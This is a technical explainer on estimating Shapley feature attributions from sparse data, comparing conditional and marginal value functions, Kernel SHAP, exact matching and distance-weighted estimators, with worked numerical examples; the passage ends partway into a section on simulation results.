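# Estimating Shapley attributions from sparse data: kernel, tree, sampling and regression methods and how they fail

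## Shapley attribution and the shortage of matching data

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for its share in the prediction. If a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default well above the average, the attribution might assign most of the excess to a short credit history and subtract a little for a steady income. Shapley attribution computes these numbers with a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Štrumbelj and Kononenko first applied the formula to predictions in 2010, according to Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) in *shapr*. It became popular after Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it as the basis for a family of methods called SHAP.

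The Shapley formula requires the model's output when only some of the features are available, but most models cannot run on a partial input. The natural substitute is the model's average prediction over past cases that share the available feature values. Real datasets often contain very few such cases, or none.

### The formula and a case by hand

Call the input whose prediction needs explaining the target point, *x*, and let the model *f* have *d* features. A coalition is a subset *S* of the features, which the calculation treats as known while it treats the rest as unknown. The value function *v(S)* is the number that stands for the model's output when only the features in *S* are known. With no features known, *v(∅)* is the mean prediction. With all of them known, *v* is simply *f(x)*. The attribution of feature *i* is then

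$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

where *D* is the set of all features and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*.

If the features are revealed one at a time, the Shapley value of feature *i* is the change in *v* when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. The fraction in the formula is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in *S* are revealed before feature *i*.

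Shapley proved that only this division has all four of the following properties. The attributions add up to *f(x)* minus the mean prediction. Two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same amount. A feature that never changes *v* gets zero. The attributions are also linear in *v*, so if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Linearity therefore shows how errors carry over: an error in estimating *v* shifts the attributions by the Shapley attributions of the error itself.

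There are two common definitions of *v(S)* for coalitions that contain some but not all of the features. The conditional value is the average prediction given that the features in *S* take the target point's values. The marginal value is also an average prediction, but it fixes the features in *S* at the target point's values and draws the other features from their overall distribution, ignoring any dependence on the features in *S*.

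In a made-up example of both, a model predicts monthly rent from a flat's size and whether it has a balcony, and the data cover ten flats.

| Flat | Number in the data | Predicted rent |
|---|---|---|
| Small, no balcony | 4 | 800 |
| Small, balcony | 1 | 900 |
| Large, no balcony | 1 | 1,200 |
| Large, balcony | 4 | 1,400 |

The target point is a large flat with a balcony, so *f(x)* = 1,400. The mean prediction over the ten flats is 1,090. Five flats are large, and their predictions average 1,360, so that is the conditional value when only size is known. Five flats have a balcony, and theirs average 1,300. There are two orders in which to reveal two features, so each feature's attribution is the mean of two differences:

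- size: ½(1,360 − 1,090) + ½(1,400 − 1,300) = 185
- balcony: ½(1,300 − 1,090) + ½(1,400 − 1,360) = 125

The two attributions sum to 310, which is 1,400 minus 1,090. The marginal value gives different numbers because it does not account for the fact that large flats in these data usually have balconies. Fixing the size at large and drawing the balcony from all ten flats, half of which have one, gives an average of 1,300 instead of 1,360. Fixing the balcony and drawing the size gives 1,150 instead of 1,300. The attributions become 230 for size and 80 for the balcony.

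Lundberg and Lee defined their attributions by the conditional value but, to make the computation manageable, assumed that the features were independent. Their method therefore estimates the marginal value, as Jullum and colleagues point out. Which of the two an analyst should use is a separate dispute. The marginal value is easy to estimate because every observation can be used for every coalition. The shortage of data arises in estimating the conditional value, and from here on "error" means error in that estimate.

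### Too many coalitions, too few observations

Shapley attributions are hard to compute for two reasons. First, *d* features form 2^*d* coalitions, which is about a thousand for ten features and over a billion for thirty. Second, one must estimate *v(S)* for each coalition from the available data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses this distinction to sort 24 algorithms.

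Much of the literature on "estimating Shapley values" addresses only the first difficulty. This is easy to miss because Kernel SHAP, the best-known method, addresses both. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) separates Kernel SHAP into an approximation over coalitions and a simple method for estimating *v(S)*, which assumes that the features are independent.

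The clever part rests on the fact that the Shapley attributions are also the solution of a weighted regression. Treat every coalition as a data point, with *v(S)* as the outcome and the presence or absence of each feature as the predictors. Give each coalition the weight

$$k(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

and the fitted coefficients are the attributions. (The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the fit to pass through the mean prediction and *f(x)*.) With ten features, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five a weight of about 0.0014, seventy times less. So Kernel SHAP draws a sample of coalitions in proportion to these weights, computes *v* for those alone, and solves the smaller regression.

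The weight *k(S)* is the "kernel" in Kernel SHAP, and the name invites a misunderstanding. In most of statistics a kernel measures how similar two observations are, so that near neighbours count for more in an average. The Shapley kernel does nothing of the kind. It depends on the size of a coalition and on nothing else, and no observation in the data enters into it. The word came from LIME, an earlier explanation method that fits a simple model to a complicated one around a single input and uses a kernel to weight the samples for the fit; Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make that regression return Shapley values. A reader who hears "Kernel SHAP" and pictures an average over similar cases has the wrong method in mind. (Methods that do average over similar cases exist, and some of them plug into Kernel SHAP, which doesn't help.)

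Later work improved how coalitions are sampled and weighted. In *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, Olsen and Jullum (2024) used fixed weights instead of the random ones that result from repeated draws, and needed 5% to 50% fewer evaluations of *v* for the same accuracy. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) introduced Leverage SHAP, which picks a coalition size uniformly at random and then a random coalition of that size. It has a proven accuracy guarantee, and the number of evaluations this requires grows only slightly faster than *d*. Its error was about half that of the optimized Kernel SHAP in the standard software.

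The newest methods choose coalitions one at a time. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, to the values of *v* computed so far. It then evaluates the coalition expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the attributions. The method also has a kernel, but this one measures similarity, treating two coalitions as alike if they have mostly the same members. Its successor, *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026), matches its accuracy and cuts the computing overhead by a factor of up to 1,634.

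All of these methods take *v* as given. Musco and Witter say in a footnote that their concern is estimation "once the values function v is fixed". If the values of *v(S)* are wrong, a better sampler of coalitions will converge faster on the wrong attributions. For this reason, people who study how to compute *v(S)* often evaluate every coalition instead of sampling. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) used only datasets with few enough features to do this (eight in their simulations, which gives 256 coalitions), so that sampling noise would not affect their comparison of ways to compute *v(S)*.

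*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) states that an estimator's errors in *v(S)* "propagate directly into the attributions". Because Shapley values are linear in *v*, the errors in the attributions are exactly the Shapley values of *e*, where *e(S)* is the error in *v(S)*. With two features, and with the mean prediction and *f(x)* correct, the first attribution is off by ½(*e*({1}) − *e*({2})) and the second by the same amount in the opposite direction. When the mean prediction and *f(x)* are correct, the errors cancel in the sum for any number of features. The most popular sanity check, that the attributions add up to *f(x)* minus the mean prediction, therefore passes even when every other *v(S)* is badly wrong.

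### Matching exactly

The most literal way to estimate the conditional value is to find the observations that agree with the target point on every feature in *S* and average the model's predictions for them. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, set this out as a procedure:

1. Put the features in some order. Start with all the observations and average their predictions.
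2. Take the first feature. Delete every observation whose value for it differs from the target point's, and average the predictions of those that remain.
3. Credit the feature with the change in the average.
4. Go on to the next feature with the reduced set, and so on to the last one. What remains at the end is the target point itself, with any exact duplicates.
5. Repeat for every order, or for a random sample of orders, and average each feature's credits.

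In the order "size, balcony", we start with all ten flats, then keep the five that match on size, then the four that also match on balcony. The averages are 1,090, 1,360 and 1,400, so size contributes 270 and the balcony 40. In the other order, the balcony contributes 210 and size 100. Averaging over the two orders again gives 185 for size and 125 for the balcony.

This example works because the features are coarse. If the records gave floor area and balcony area to the square centimetre, and the model's predictions stayed the same, no other flat would match the target on either feature. Whichever feature came first, step 2 would delete the other nine flats, and the average would jump from 1,090 to 1,400. The first feature would get 310 and the second nothing, so each would get 155 when averaged over the two orders.

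Sundararajan and Najmi observe that this happens whenever every feature value of the target point is unique in the data. The feature that comes first takes the whole difference, the others get zero, and each of the *d* features comes first equally often. Every attribution is therefore

$$\phi_i=\frac{f(x)-\text{mean prediction}}{d}$$

This expression depends on the model only through its prediction at the target and its average prediction, so it doesn't reflect how the model uses any particular feature. A model that uses one feature and ignores nine would get the same flat explanation as a model that uses all ten equally.

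Sundararajan and Najmi tested exact matching on a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten features. They explained a linear model that used three of the features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The model's output did not depend on the other seven, which are called dummy features, but exact matching still gave them non-zero attributions. The attributions differed between features because some patients shared some values. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the data would remove these matches and make all ten attributions identical.

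Exact matches can be scarce even when every feature is a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 observations of twenty independent, evenly split yes-or-no features. A coalition of ten features has 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so the target point will have about one match besides itself on average. More than half of the roughly one million coalitions are at least that large. If the target point is not in the data, it may have no match at all, and the average is undefined.

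### An irrelevant feature that gets half the credit

*Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which the right answer is not in dispute. The model is *f* = 10·*x₂*, which ignores *x₁*, and the two features are independent standard normal variables. The data consist of 100 observations, including an outlier at (5, 1). This outlier is the target point, and the model's prediction for it is 10.

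Exact matching needs three averages:

- With no features known, the average of 10·*x₂* over all 100 observations is about 0.
- With *x₁* = 5 known, a single observation matches, the target itself, and the average is 10. The correct value is 0, because *x₁* carries no information about *x₂*.
- With *x₂* = 1 known, the average is 10. This is correct, since every observation with *x₂* = 1 has a prediction of 10, however many of them there are.

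So *x₁* receives ½(10 − 0) + ½(10 − 10) = 5, and *x₂* also receives 5. The correct attributions are 0 for *x₁* and 10 for *x₂*. A single error of 10 in *v*({1}) has moved half of the credit to *x₁*, a feature that the model never uses.

With exact matching, the attributions of 5 and 5 do not result from the target being an outlier. Both features are continuous, so a target at (0.3, 1) would also have no exact matches in the data and would get the same attributions. Being an outlier matters once an analyst accepts near matches. A point at 0.3 has plenty of neighbours among 100 observations, but a point at 5 has none, because a standard normal variable exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws. The outlier lies in a low-density region, a part of the input space where observations are rare, so accepting near matches does not fix the shortage there.

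Sundararajan and Najmi give a similar-looking example that makes a different point. Their model is *f* = *y*², which ignores *x*. Nearly all cases are at (1, 1) or (1, 2), and a tiny fraction are at (5, 5). At (5, 5) the prediction is 25 and the mean is about 2.5, and the two features get 11.25 each. A dummy feature again receives half, but no amount of extra data would change it. In that population *x* = 5 really does imply *y* = 5, so learning *x* really does settle the prediction, and the conditional value correctly reflects this. Shapley's guarantee of zero covers a feature that never changes *v*, and a feature that the model ignores can still change *v* by being informative about one that it uses. (Some people take this as a reason to prefer the marginal value.)

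In Zhao's example the two features are independent and the credit is a mistake. But a single row with *x₁* = 5 and a high prediction could result from a real dependence between the features or from chance, and we can't tell which from the data.

### Two sources of error

Zhao and colleagues separate the mistakes that come from having too little data from those that come from the method. Let *v̂_N* be an estimate of *v* from *N* observations, and let *v̂_∞* be the value that the same method would settle on with unlimited data. Then

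$$\hat v_N(S)-v(S)=\bigl(\hat v_N(S)-\hat v_\infty(S)\bigr)+\bigl(\hat v_\infty(S)-v(S)\bigr)$$

The first bracket is the estimation error, which arises because the data are finite. The second is the approximation error, which remains even with unlimited data because the method's assumptions are wrong. Since attributions are linear in *v*, the error in each attribution splits the same way. Zhao and colleagues call the part from estimation error "observation bias" and the part from approximation error "structural bias". In their example, the estimation error of 10 in *v*({1}) becomes an observation bias of 5 in the attribution of *x₁*.

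By this account, exact matching has no structural bias, because with enough data the average over matching observations converges to the true conditional value. This requires values to repeat. If *x₁* is truly continuous, a second observation at exactly 5 never appears, so the estimate of *v*({1}) stays at 10 however much data is collected, and the definition would strictly count the error as approximation error. It makes more sense to assume that values are recorded to a fixed number of decimals, so that a second 5.00 eventually appears, though this may take an impractical amount of data.

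The marginal value uses all the observations for every coalition, so its estimation error shrinks quickly as data is added, but it can be a biased substitute for the conditional value when features are dependent. In Zhao's example, the features are independent, and it correctly gives *x₁* exactly 0. For the flats, it gives size 230, while the conditional answer is 185. If the ten flats represent their population faithfully, adding more would not reduce this structural bias of 45. The extreme case is to fill in the unknown features with one fixed set of values, called a baseline. This has no estimation error because nothing is estimated, but its approximation error can be arbitrarily large.

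Reducing the variance of a Shapley estimate tends to increase its bias, and vice versa. When too few observations match the target point, the only way to steady the average is to include observations that do not match, either directly or through a fitted model. Both approaches replace the missing data with an assumption about how the non-matching observations relate to the matching ones, such as that nearby values behave alike, that the features are normally distributed, or that they are independent. If the assumption is false, it causes a bias that more data cannot remove. Weakening the assumption to avoid that bias makes the estimate depend more on the few real matches, which raises its variance.

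This tendency has exceptions. More data reduce the estimation error without any drawback, and a true assumption has no drawback either. Some false assumptions may also not reduce the amount of data needed. Zhao and colleagues note that when features are dependent, drawing each unknown feature separately from its own distribution, as some methods do, does not necessarily require less data than the conditional value itself, because the draws include combinations that never occur.

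The trade-off also depends on where the target point lies. Suppose an analyst wants each average to use about twenty of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. Around 0, a window extending 0.25 in each direction is enough. Around 5, the window must extend more than 4 in each direction, so the average covers cases where *x₁* is above roughly 0.8 instead of cases where *x₁* is close to 5. This would not matter in Zhao's example, because *x₁* is irrelevant there. If the prediction did depend on *x₁*, the average would mostly describe cases quite unlike the one being explained.

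## Choosing between conditional and marginal values

An analyst can avoid most of this shortage by replacing the conditional value with the marginal value or a fixed baseline, neither of which requires observations that match the target point. These measure something different, however. The conditional value describes what someone could infer about the prediction from knowing some of the features, while the marginal value describes what the model does when someone sets some of its inputs and lets the rest vary at random. This choice therefore comes before the choice of estimator. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley attribution. The conditional and marginal values are equal if the features are all independent.

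Researchers have argued about the choice since 2019. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, writes that the choice "is not a settled matter" and notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP software for tree models, use the marginal value by default. The same year, Olsen and Christensen described the conditional value as standard and set the marginal value aside in one sentence.

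### Filling in the unknown features

The alternatives to the conditional value all use hybrid samples. A hybrid sample is an artificial input that combines the target point's values on *S* with values from elsewhere on the other features, and *v(S)* is the model's average prediction over such inputs. There are four common rules for supplying the missing values:

- A fixed baseline takes all of them from one reference input, such as an average customer.
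- The marginal rule takes all of them from one randomly chosen observation, and repeats this for many observations. The unknown features keep their dependence on each other and lose only their dependence on *S*.
- The product of marginals takes each missing value from a separately chosen observation, which removes all the dependence.
- The uniform rule picks each missing value at random from the feature's whole range, however rare that value is in the data.

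In the example of the ten flats, the target was a large flat with a balcony and a predicted rent of 1,400. If the baseline is a small flat without a balcony, *v* is 800 with nothing known, 1,200 when only size is known and 900 when only the balcony is known. Size gets 450 and the balcony 150, which add up to the difference between the target's predicted rent and the baseline's, rather than the target's difference from the mean. Marginal attributions are always averages of baseline attributions, so repeating the calculation with each of the ten flats as the baseline and averaging the results gives 230 and 80, the marginal attributions found earlier.

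The product of marginals treats size and balconies as independent, so the starting point, the average prediction with nothing known, is 1,075 instead of the true mean of 1,090. Size gets 237.50 and the balcony 87.50, for a total of 325 instead of 310. Sundararajan and Najmi use a similar mismatch to show that the product of marginals and the marginal rule are not interchangeable.

Zhao and colleagues compare how much data the rules need by counting the combinations of values that the data would have to cover. Take ten yes-or-no features, five of them known:

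| Choice | Combinations to cover |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 1 |
| Marginal | Those of the five unknown features that occur, at most 32 |
| Product of marginals, uniform | All 32, including any that never occur |
| Conditional | Those of all ten features that occur, at most 1,024 |

An average usually stabilizes long before the data cover every combination. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the observation bias of the marginal, product and uniform attributions levelled off at about 1,000 observations.

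Baselines are hard to choose. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a linear model with sex as an input and a baseline of all zeros. If men are coded as 0, a man's sex gets an attribution of 0. If men are coded as 1, it gets −10, although the model and the man are the same. Sundararajan and Najmi see the freedom to choose as useful. A bank could pick a baseline with the same age as the rejected applicant, so that the explanation credits only things the applicant can change.

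### The case for the conditional value

For someone who knows only the features in *S*, the conditional value is the guess of the model's output with the smallest expected squared error. Aas and colleagues give this as one reason for using conditional values. On this view, an attribution should reflect how much a feature reveals about the prediction and should not depend on how the model's formula is written.

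An example from Zhao and colleagues shows what is at stake. Two features record the same quantity in different units, so that *x₁* = 2·*x₂* in every case, and both have a mean of zero. There are two models:

$$f_1=10x_1+x_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2=x_1+19x_2$$

Replacing *x₁* with 2·*x₂* turns both into 21·*x₂*, so they make the same prediction for every input that can occur. At the target point (2, 1), both predict 21. For a linear model, a feature's marginal attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. The marginal attributions are therefore 20 and 1 for *f₁*, but 2 and 19 for *f₂*.

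For the conditional value, knowing either feature is enough to determine the other, so *v* is 0 when neither is known and 21 when one or both are. Each feature therefore gets ½(21 − 0) + ½(21 − 21) = 10.5 in both models.

The marginal attributions correctly reflect the formulas, which differ at (2, 0), where *f₁* gives 20 and *f₂* gives 2. But (2, 0) can never occur, so someone who cares only about actual predictions has no reason to prefer one account over the other.

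The same thing happens with trained models. Zhao and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a tree-based model on census data that included weekly working time twice, once in hours and once in minutes. Of the two features, only hours received any marginal credit.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, state the general result that any two models that agree on all the inputs that can occur have the same conditional attributions, while their marginal attributions can differ. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data, yet the average marginal attribution of sex fell to zero. The conditional attributions of the two networks were similar. Any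 sex bias in the original predictions largely remained, and an auditor who looked only at marginal attributions would have missed it.

Frye and colleagues also object to the hybrid samples. A model isn't trained on impossible inputs, so its output for them may be arbitrary, which they call a "garbage-in-garbage-out" problem. To test how much this matters, they generated 10,000 points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. The other 1% were outliers, whose first five features reflected the opposite number from the rest. An outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly.

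A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest attributions to the first five features. With the marginal value, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Far fewer failed with the conditional value. The marginal value did worse because it mixes features from different points. Combining features from a point with hidden number 0 and a point with hidden number 1 creates an outlier, so the marginal averages included many outliers that were not in the data.

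This is better evidence than most in the dispute, because the right answer comes from how the points were made and not from either value function. In other experiments, the choice of benchmark more or less decides the result. Aas and colleagues measured errors against the exact conditional attributions, so a method based on the marginal value was bound to do badly when features were dependent. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) measured errors in linear models against the marginal attribution, which is each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, so the conditional value was bound to do badly.

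Such comparisons do show how much the choice can matter. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicted mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, and summed the attributions within groups of related features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their conditional estimate lowered it most under Kernel SHAP.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

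The main objection to the conditional value is that it can give credit to a dummy feature. Sundararajan and Najmi's model *f* = *y*², mentioned earlier, is the standard example. The inputs have the following distribution, where ε is a tiny probability:

| Probability | *x* | *y* | *f* = *y*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Under the conditional value, knowing either feature of the target point (5, 5) leaves only the first row possible. So *v* rises from about 2.5 to 25 whichever feature comes first, and each gets 11.25. Under the marginal value, fixing *x* at 5 leaves the average at 2.5 because the model does not use *x*, so *x* gets 0 and *y* gets 22.5.

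The table gives the distribution exactly, so the 11.25 for *x* is not an estimation error. Anyone who finds it unacceptable is objecting to the conditional value itself, and none of the estimators in the following sections will resolve that objection.

Conditional attributions can also move in the wrong direction. Another of Sundararajan and Najmi's models is *f* = 100*x* + *y*, where (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. The model's output rises with *y*, but the conditional attribution of *y* works out to about +16.1 at (1, 0) and −7.9 at (1, 1). This happens because *y* = 0 guarantees *x* = 1, which adds 100 to the output, while *y* = 1 leaves *x* uncertain. Someone comparing the two explanations could easily conclude that a higher *y* lowers the prediction. The marginal attributions of *y* at the same points are −0.67 and +0.33.

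In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the dummy effect in health-survey data on 25,535 people. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Then they added body mass index to the features to be explained, but not to the model. Body mass index received conditional credit because it correlates with features the model uses, and the attributions of those features shrank. So a conditional attribution depends on which features the analyst chooses to list, even if the model stays the same.

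The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a linear model with two features, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. If the model does not use *x₁* and multiplies *x₂* by β, and the features have correlation ρ, then the attribution to *x₁* is ½ρβ*x₁*. This follows from a formula in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024). With a correlation of 0.8, a coefficient of 10 and *x₁* = 1, the unused feature's attribution is 4.

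Janzing and colleagues trace the problem to a confusion between observing and intervening. Observing that *x₁* has a certain value changes what one should expect of the features associated with it, but setting *x₁* to that value does not. They also distinguish a person's real features from the numbers fed into the model. Income may affect savings in the world, but typing a new number into the income field does not change the savings field. These numbers cause the output, so to find each one's effect, one sets some of them and leaves the others with their usual distribution, as the marginal value does. The argument does not require knowing how the real features cause one another, which is a large practical advantage.

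Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional value fundamentally flawed. For two features, a causal version of Shapley attribution reveals the cause before the effect. The conditional attributions are the average of the results for *x₁* causing *x₂* and for *x₂* causing *x₁*, so Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional value treats each correlated feature as a cause of the other. The algebra is correct, but Shapley attribution averages over all orders by definition, whatever the value function. The conclusion follows only if each order is a causal claim, and someone who uses *v(S)* as a best guess makes no such claim. The criticism does apply to anyone who reads a conditional attribution as the effect of changing a feature.

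Sundararajan and Najmi favour the fixed baseline. They proved that it is the only method that meets certain conditions on the model itself, including zero credit for dummy features and no reversals like the one above. The proof takes the baseline as given, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

### How often hybrid samples fall outside the data

Some hybrid samples are absurd, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of work experience. Zhao and colleagues measured how common such inputs are in two datasets, one of hourly bike rentals and one of census records:

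1. They generated hybrid samples under each of the four rules.
2. They trained a classifier to distinguish real training rows from uniform hybrids.
3. They used this one classifier to score the hybrids from all four rules. The score estimates the probability that a row is real.
4. They counted a hybrid as out of distribution if its score was below 0.3.

| Rule | Bike Sharing | Census Income |
|---|---|---|
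| Uniform | 0.866 | 0.901 |
| Product of marginals | 0.757 | 0.690 |
| Fixed baseline | 0.666 | 0.756 |
| Marginal | 0.538 | 0.448 |

So about half of the marginal hybrids counted as out of distribution, and the other rules did worse. But these rates depend on the design of the test. A higher threshold would count more hybrids. The classifier learned to recognize uniform hybrids, the crudest kind, and may have missed subtler impossibilities in the marginal ones. It may also have given low scores to rare but real rows, and the published table has no rate for real rows that would show how often this happened.

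The ranking of the rules is more reliable than the rates. Zhao and colleagues also computed a threshold-free distance between the scores of real and hybrid rows. It is 0 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. The marginal rule had the smallest distance in both datasets (0.578 and 0.524), and the other rules ranked in the same order as in the table.

Defenders of the marginal value can accept all of this and reply that probing a model outside its data is legitimate when the question is how the model behaves. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model uses body mass index or weight. The only way to find out is to vary one without the other, and many of the inputs that do so will be unusual or impossible. Chen, Covert and colleagues consider marginal attributions useful for debugging because they can tell correlated features apart in this way.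 Rozenfeld treats poor extrapolation as a practical problem that analysts can partly remedy. (One remedy is to give unlikely hybrids less weight, which "What to do when the data are too few" takes up.)

The reply is convincing for a developer testing a model, but much less so when a bank sends a customer the attributions as the reasons for a decision. Some of those attributions may depend on the model's predictions for people who could not exist, and neither the bank nor the customer has any interest in those predictions.

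### Which question calls for which value

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the attributions should be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and that neither value is right in general. They give an experiment for each case.

In the first, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and reset up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable, because in their model a feature's marginal attribution is how much resetting it to its average changes the log odds of default. The marginal ranking is still the right one for an applicant who wants to know which entries on the form counted against them.

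In the second experiment, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes the lasso had dropped. Crediting dummy features is an advantage when the model is used only to learn about the world.

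Fairness audits can need both conditional and marginal values. *Shapley Explanations*, a chapter of an online review, repeats an example by Merrick and Taly in which a moving company's model selects applicants by sex alone. Sex correlates with lifting capacity, so conditional attribution gives part of the credit to lifting capacity and makes the model look less biased than it is. Marginal attribution can hide bias when a lender's model has no input for race but uses the applicant's postcode. The marginal attribution of race is then zero by definition, but a conditional attribution can show that the predictions correlate with race.

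The same chapter distinguishes two questions that a loan applicant might ask. The marginal value suits the first, "What if I resubmit the form with a higher income?", because it is only about the model. Answering the second, "What if I earned more?", requires a causal model of how income affects savings, because earning more in the real world would probably raise the applicant's savings too. Neither the marginal nor the conditional value contains such a model. A conditional attribution only reflects that people with higher incomes tend to have more savings, whatever the reason.

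User reactions do not help much with the choice. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed explanations based on eight value functions to 37 analysts, including professional fraud reviewers, over 3,735 case reviews. None made the analysts' decisions reliably more accurate. Conditional attributions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no explanation. The analysts rated the product of marginals clearest, even though it ignores all dependence between features.

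| Question | Value |
|---|---|
| Which inputs does the model use? | Marginal |
| How would the output change if one entry changed and the others stayed the same? | Marginal |
| Why does this case differ from one particular reference case? | Fixed baseline |
| What does knowing this feature reveal about the prediction? | Conditional |
| Do the predictions follow a feature that the model does not take as an input? | Conditional |
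| Which features carry information about the outcome in the world? | Conditional, if the model is accurate |
| What would happen if the person's circumstances changed? | Neither, without a causal model |

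## Averaging over similar observations: kernels and cohorts

Exact matching usually finds too few observations to estimate the conditional value. The simplest remedy is to accept near matches. Aas and colleagues use an ordinary statistical kernel, which gives each observation a weight that falls with its distance from the target point. Cohort Shapley gives full weight to every observation that is similar enough to the target and no weight to the rest.

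### Weighting observations by distance

To estimate *v(S)* at a target point *x*, Aas and colleagues' "empirical" method takes four steps:

1. Measure how far each observation *xⁱ* is from the target, using only the features in *S*:

$$D_S(x,x^i)=\sqrt{\frac{(x_S-x^i_S)^{\top}\,\Sigma_S^{-1}\,(x_S-x^i_S)}{|S|}}$$

2. Turn each distance into a weight, $w_i=\exp\left(-D_S^2/2\sigma^2\right)$, where the bandwidth σ sets how quickly the weights fall.
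3. Sort the observations by weight and keep the heaviest, for instance just enough to hold 90% of the total weight, and no more than 5,000.
4. Combine the target's values on *S* with each kept observation's values on the other features, run the model on these hybrid samples, and take the weighted average of the predictions.

In step 1, Σ_S is the covariance matrix of the features in *S*. The formula is the Mahalanobis distance with an added division by |*S*|. The Mahalanobis distance measures differences in units of standard deviation and accounts for correlation between features. Dividing by |*S*| keeps distances comparable between small and large coalitions.

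With one known feature and a bandwidth of 0.1, an observation 0.1 standard deviations from the target has a weight of 0.61. The weight falls to 0.14 at 0.2 standard deviations, 0.01 at 0.3, and practically zero at 0.5.

Many observations with very unequal weights may carry little information. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted observations that would be as informative as the weighted set:

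$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four observations at distances of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have weights of 1, 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01, which give an effective sample size of about 2.2. The effective sample size equals the number of observations when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one observation dominates. It depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so it never falls below 1, even if the nearest observation is far away. A low value means that the average is noisy, but the neighbours may not resemble the target even when the value is high.

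### Choosing the bandwidth

A small σ puts most of the weight on a few close observations, so the estimate has little bias but high variance. A large σ does the reverse. As σ grows without limit, the weights become equal and the estimate becomes the marginal value.

To choose σ, Aas and colleagues treat the weighted average as a regression, with the predictions on the hybrid samples as the outcome and the features in *S* as the predictors. They can then use AICc, a criterion that Hurvich and colleagues developed for regressions of this kind. It picks the σ with the lowest value of

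$$\log\hat\tau^2+\frac{1+\mathrm{tr}(H)/n}{1-(\mathrm{tr}(H)+2)/n}$$

Here *n* is the number of observations, and τ̂² is the mean squared difference between each observation's outcome and the weighted average around that observation. This shrinks as the bandwidth narrows, because each observation increasingly predicts itself. *H* is the matrix of weights after scaling each row to add up to 1. Its trace tr(*H*), the sum of its diagonal, rises from 1 when everything has equal weight to *n* when each observation uses only itself, so the second term penalizes narrow bandwidths. (Aas and colleagues' paper has a 2 in place of the last *n*. This looks like a misprint, since it would make the penalty negative.)

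In principle, every coalition and every target point needs its own σ. Aas and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation because it shares one σ among all coalitions of the same size, and another that fixes σ at 0.1. With three features, the shared version was about as accurate as the full one. Choosing σ by AICc was more accurate than fixing it when the features were normally distributed and the model was linear, but less accurate when the features were skewed and heavy-tailed.

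AICc can choose a σ that is too narrow for unusual points. Because τ̂² averages over all observations, most of which lie where data are plentiful, the chosen σ suits those regions. A target in a low-density region gets the same σ, although it may need a much wider one to have any neighbours.

### Accuracy in simulations

Aas and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, for which they could compute the correct conditional attributions. In each of ten rounds they drew 2,000 training observations, fitted a model and explained 100 new predictions. They used three or ten features, linear and step-shaped relationships, and normal and skewed distributions. The three-feature tests also included two-peaked distributions.

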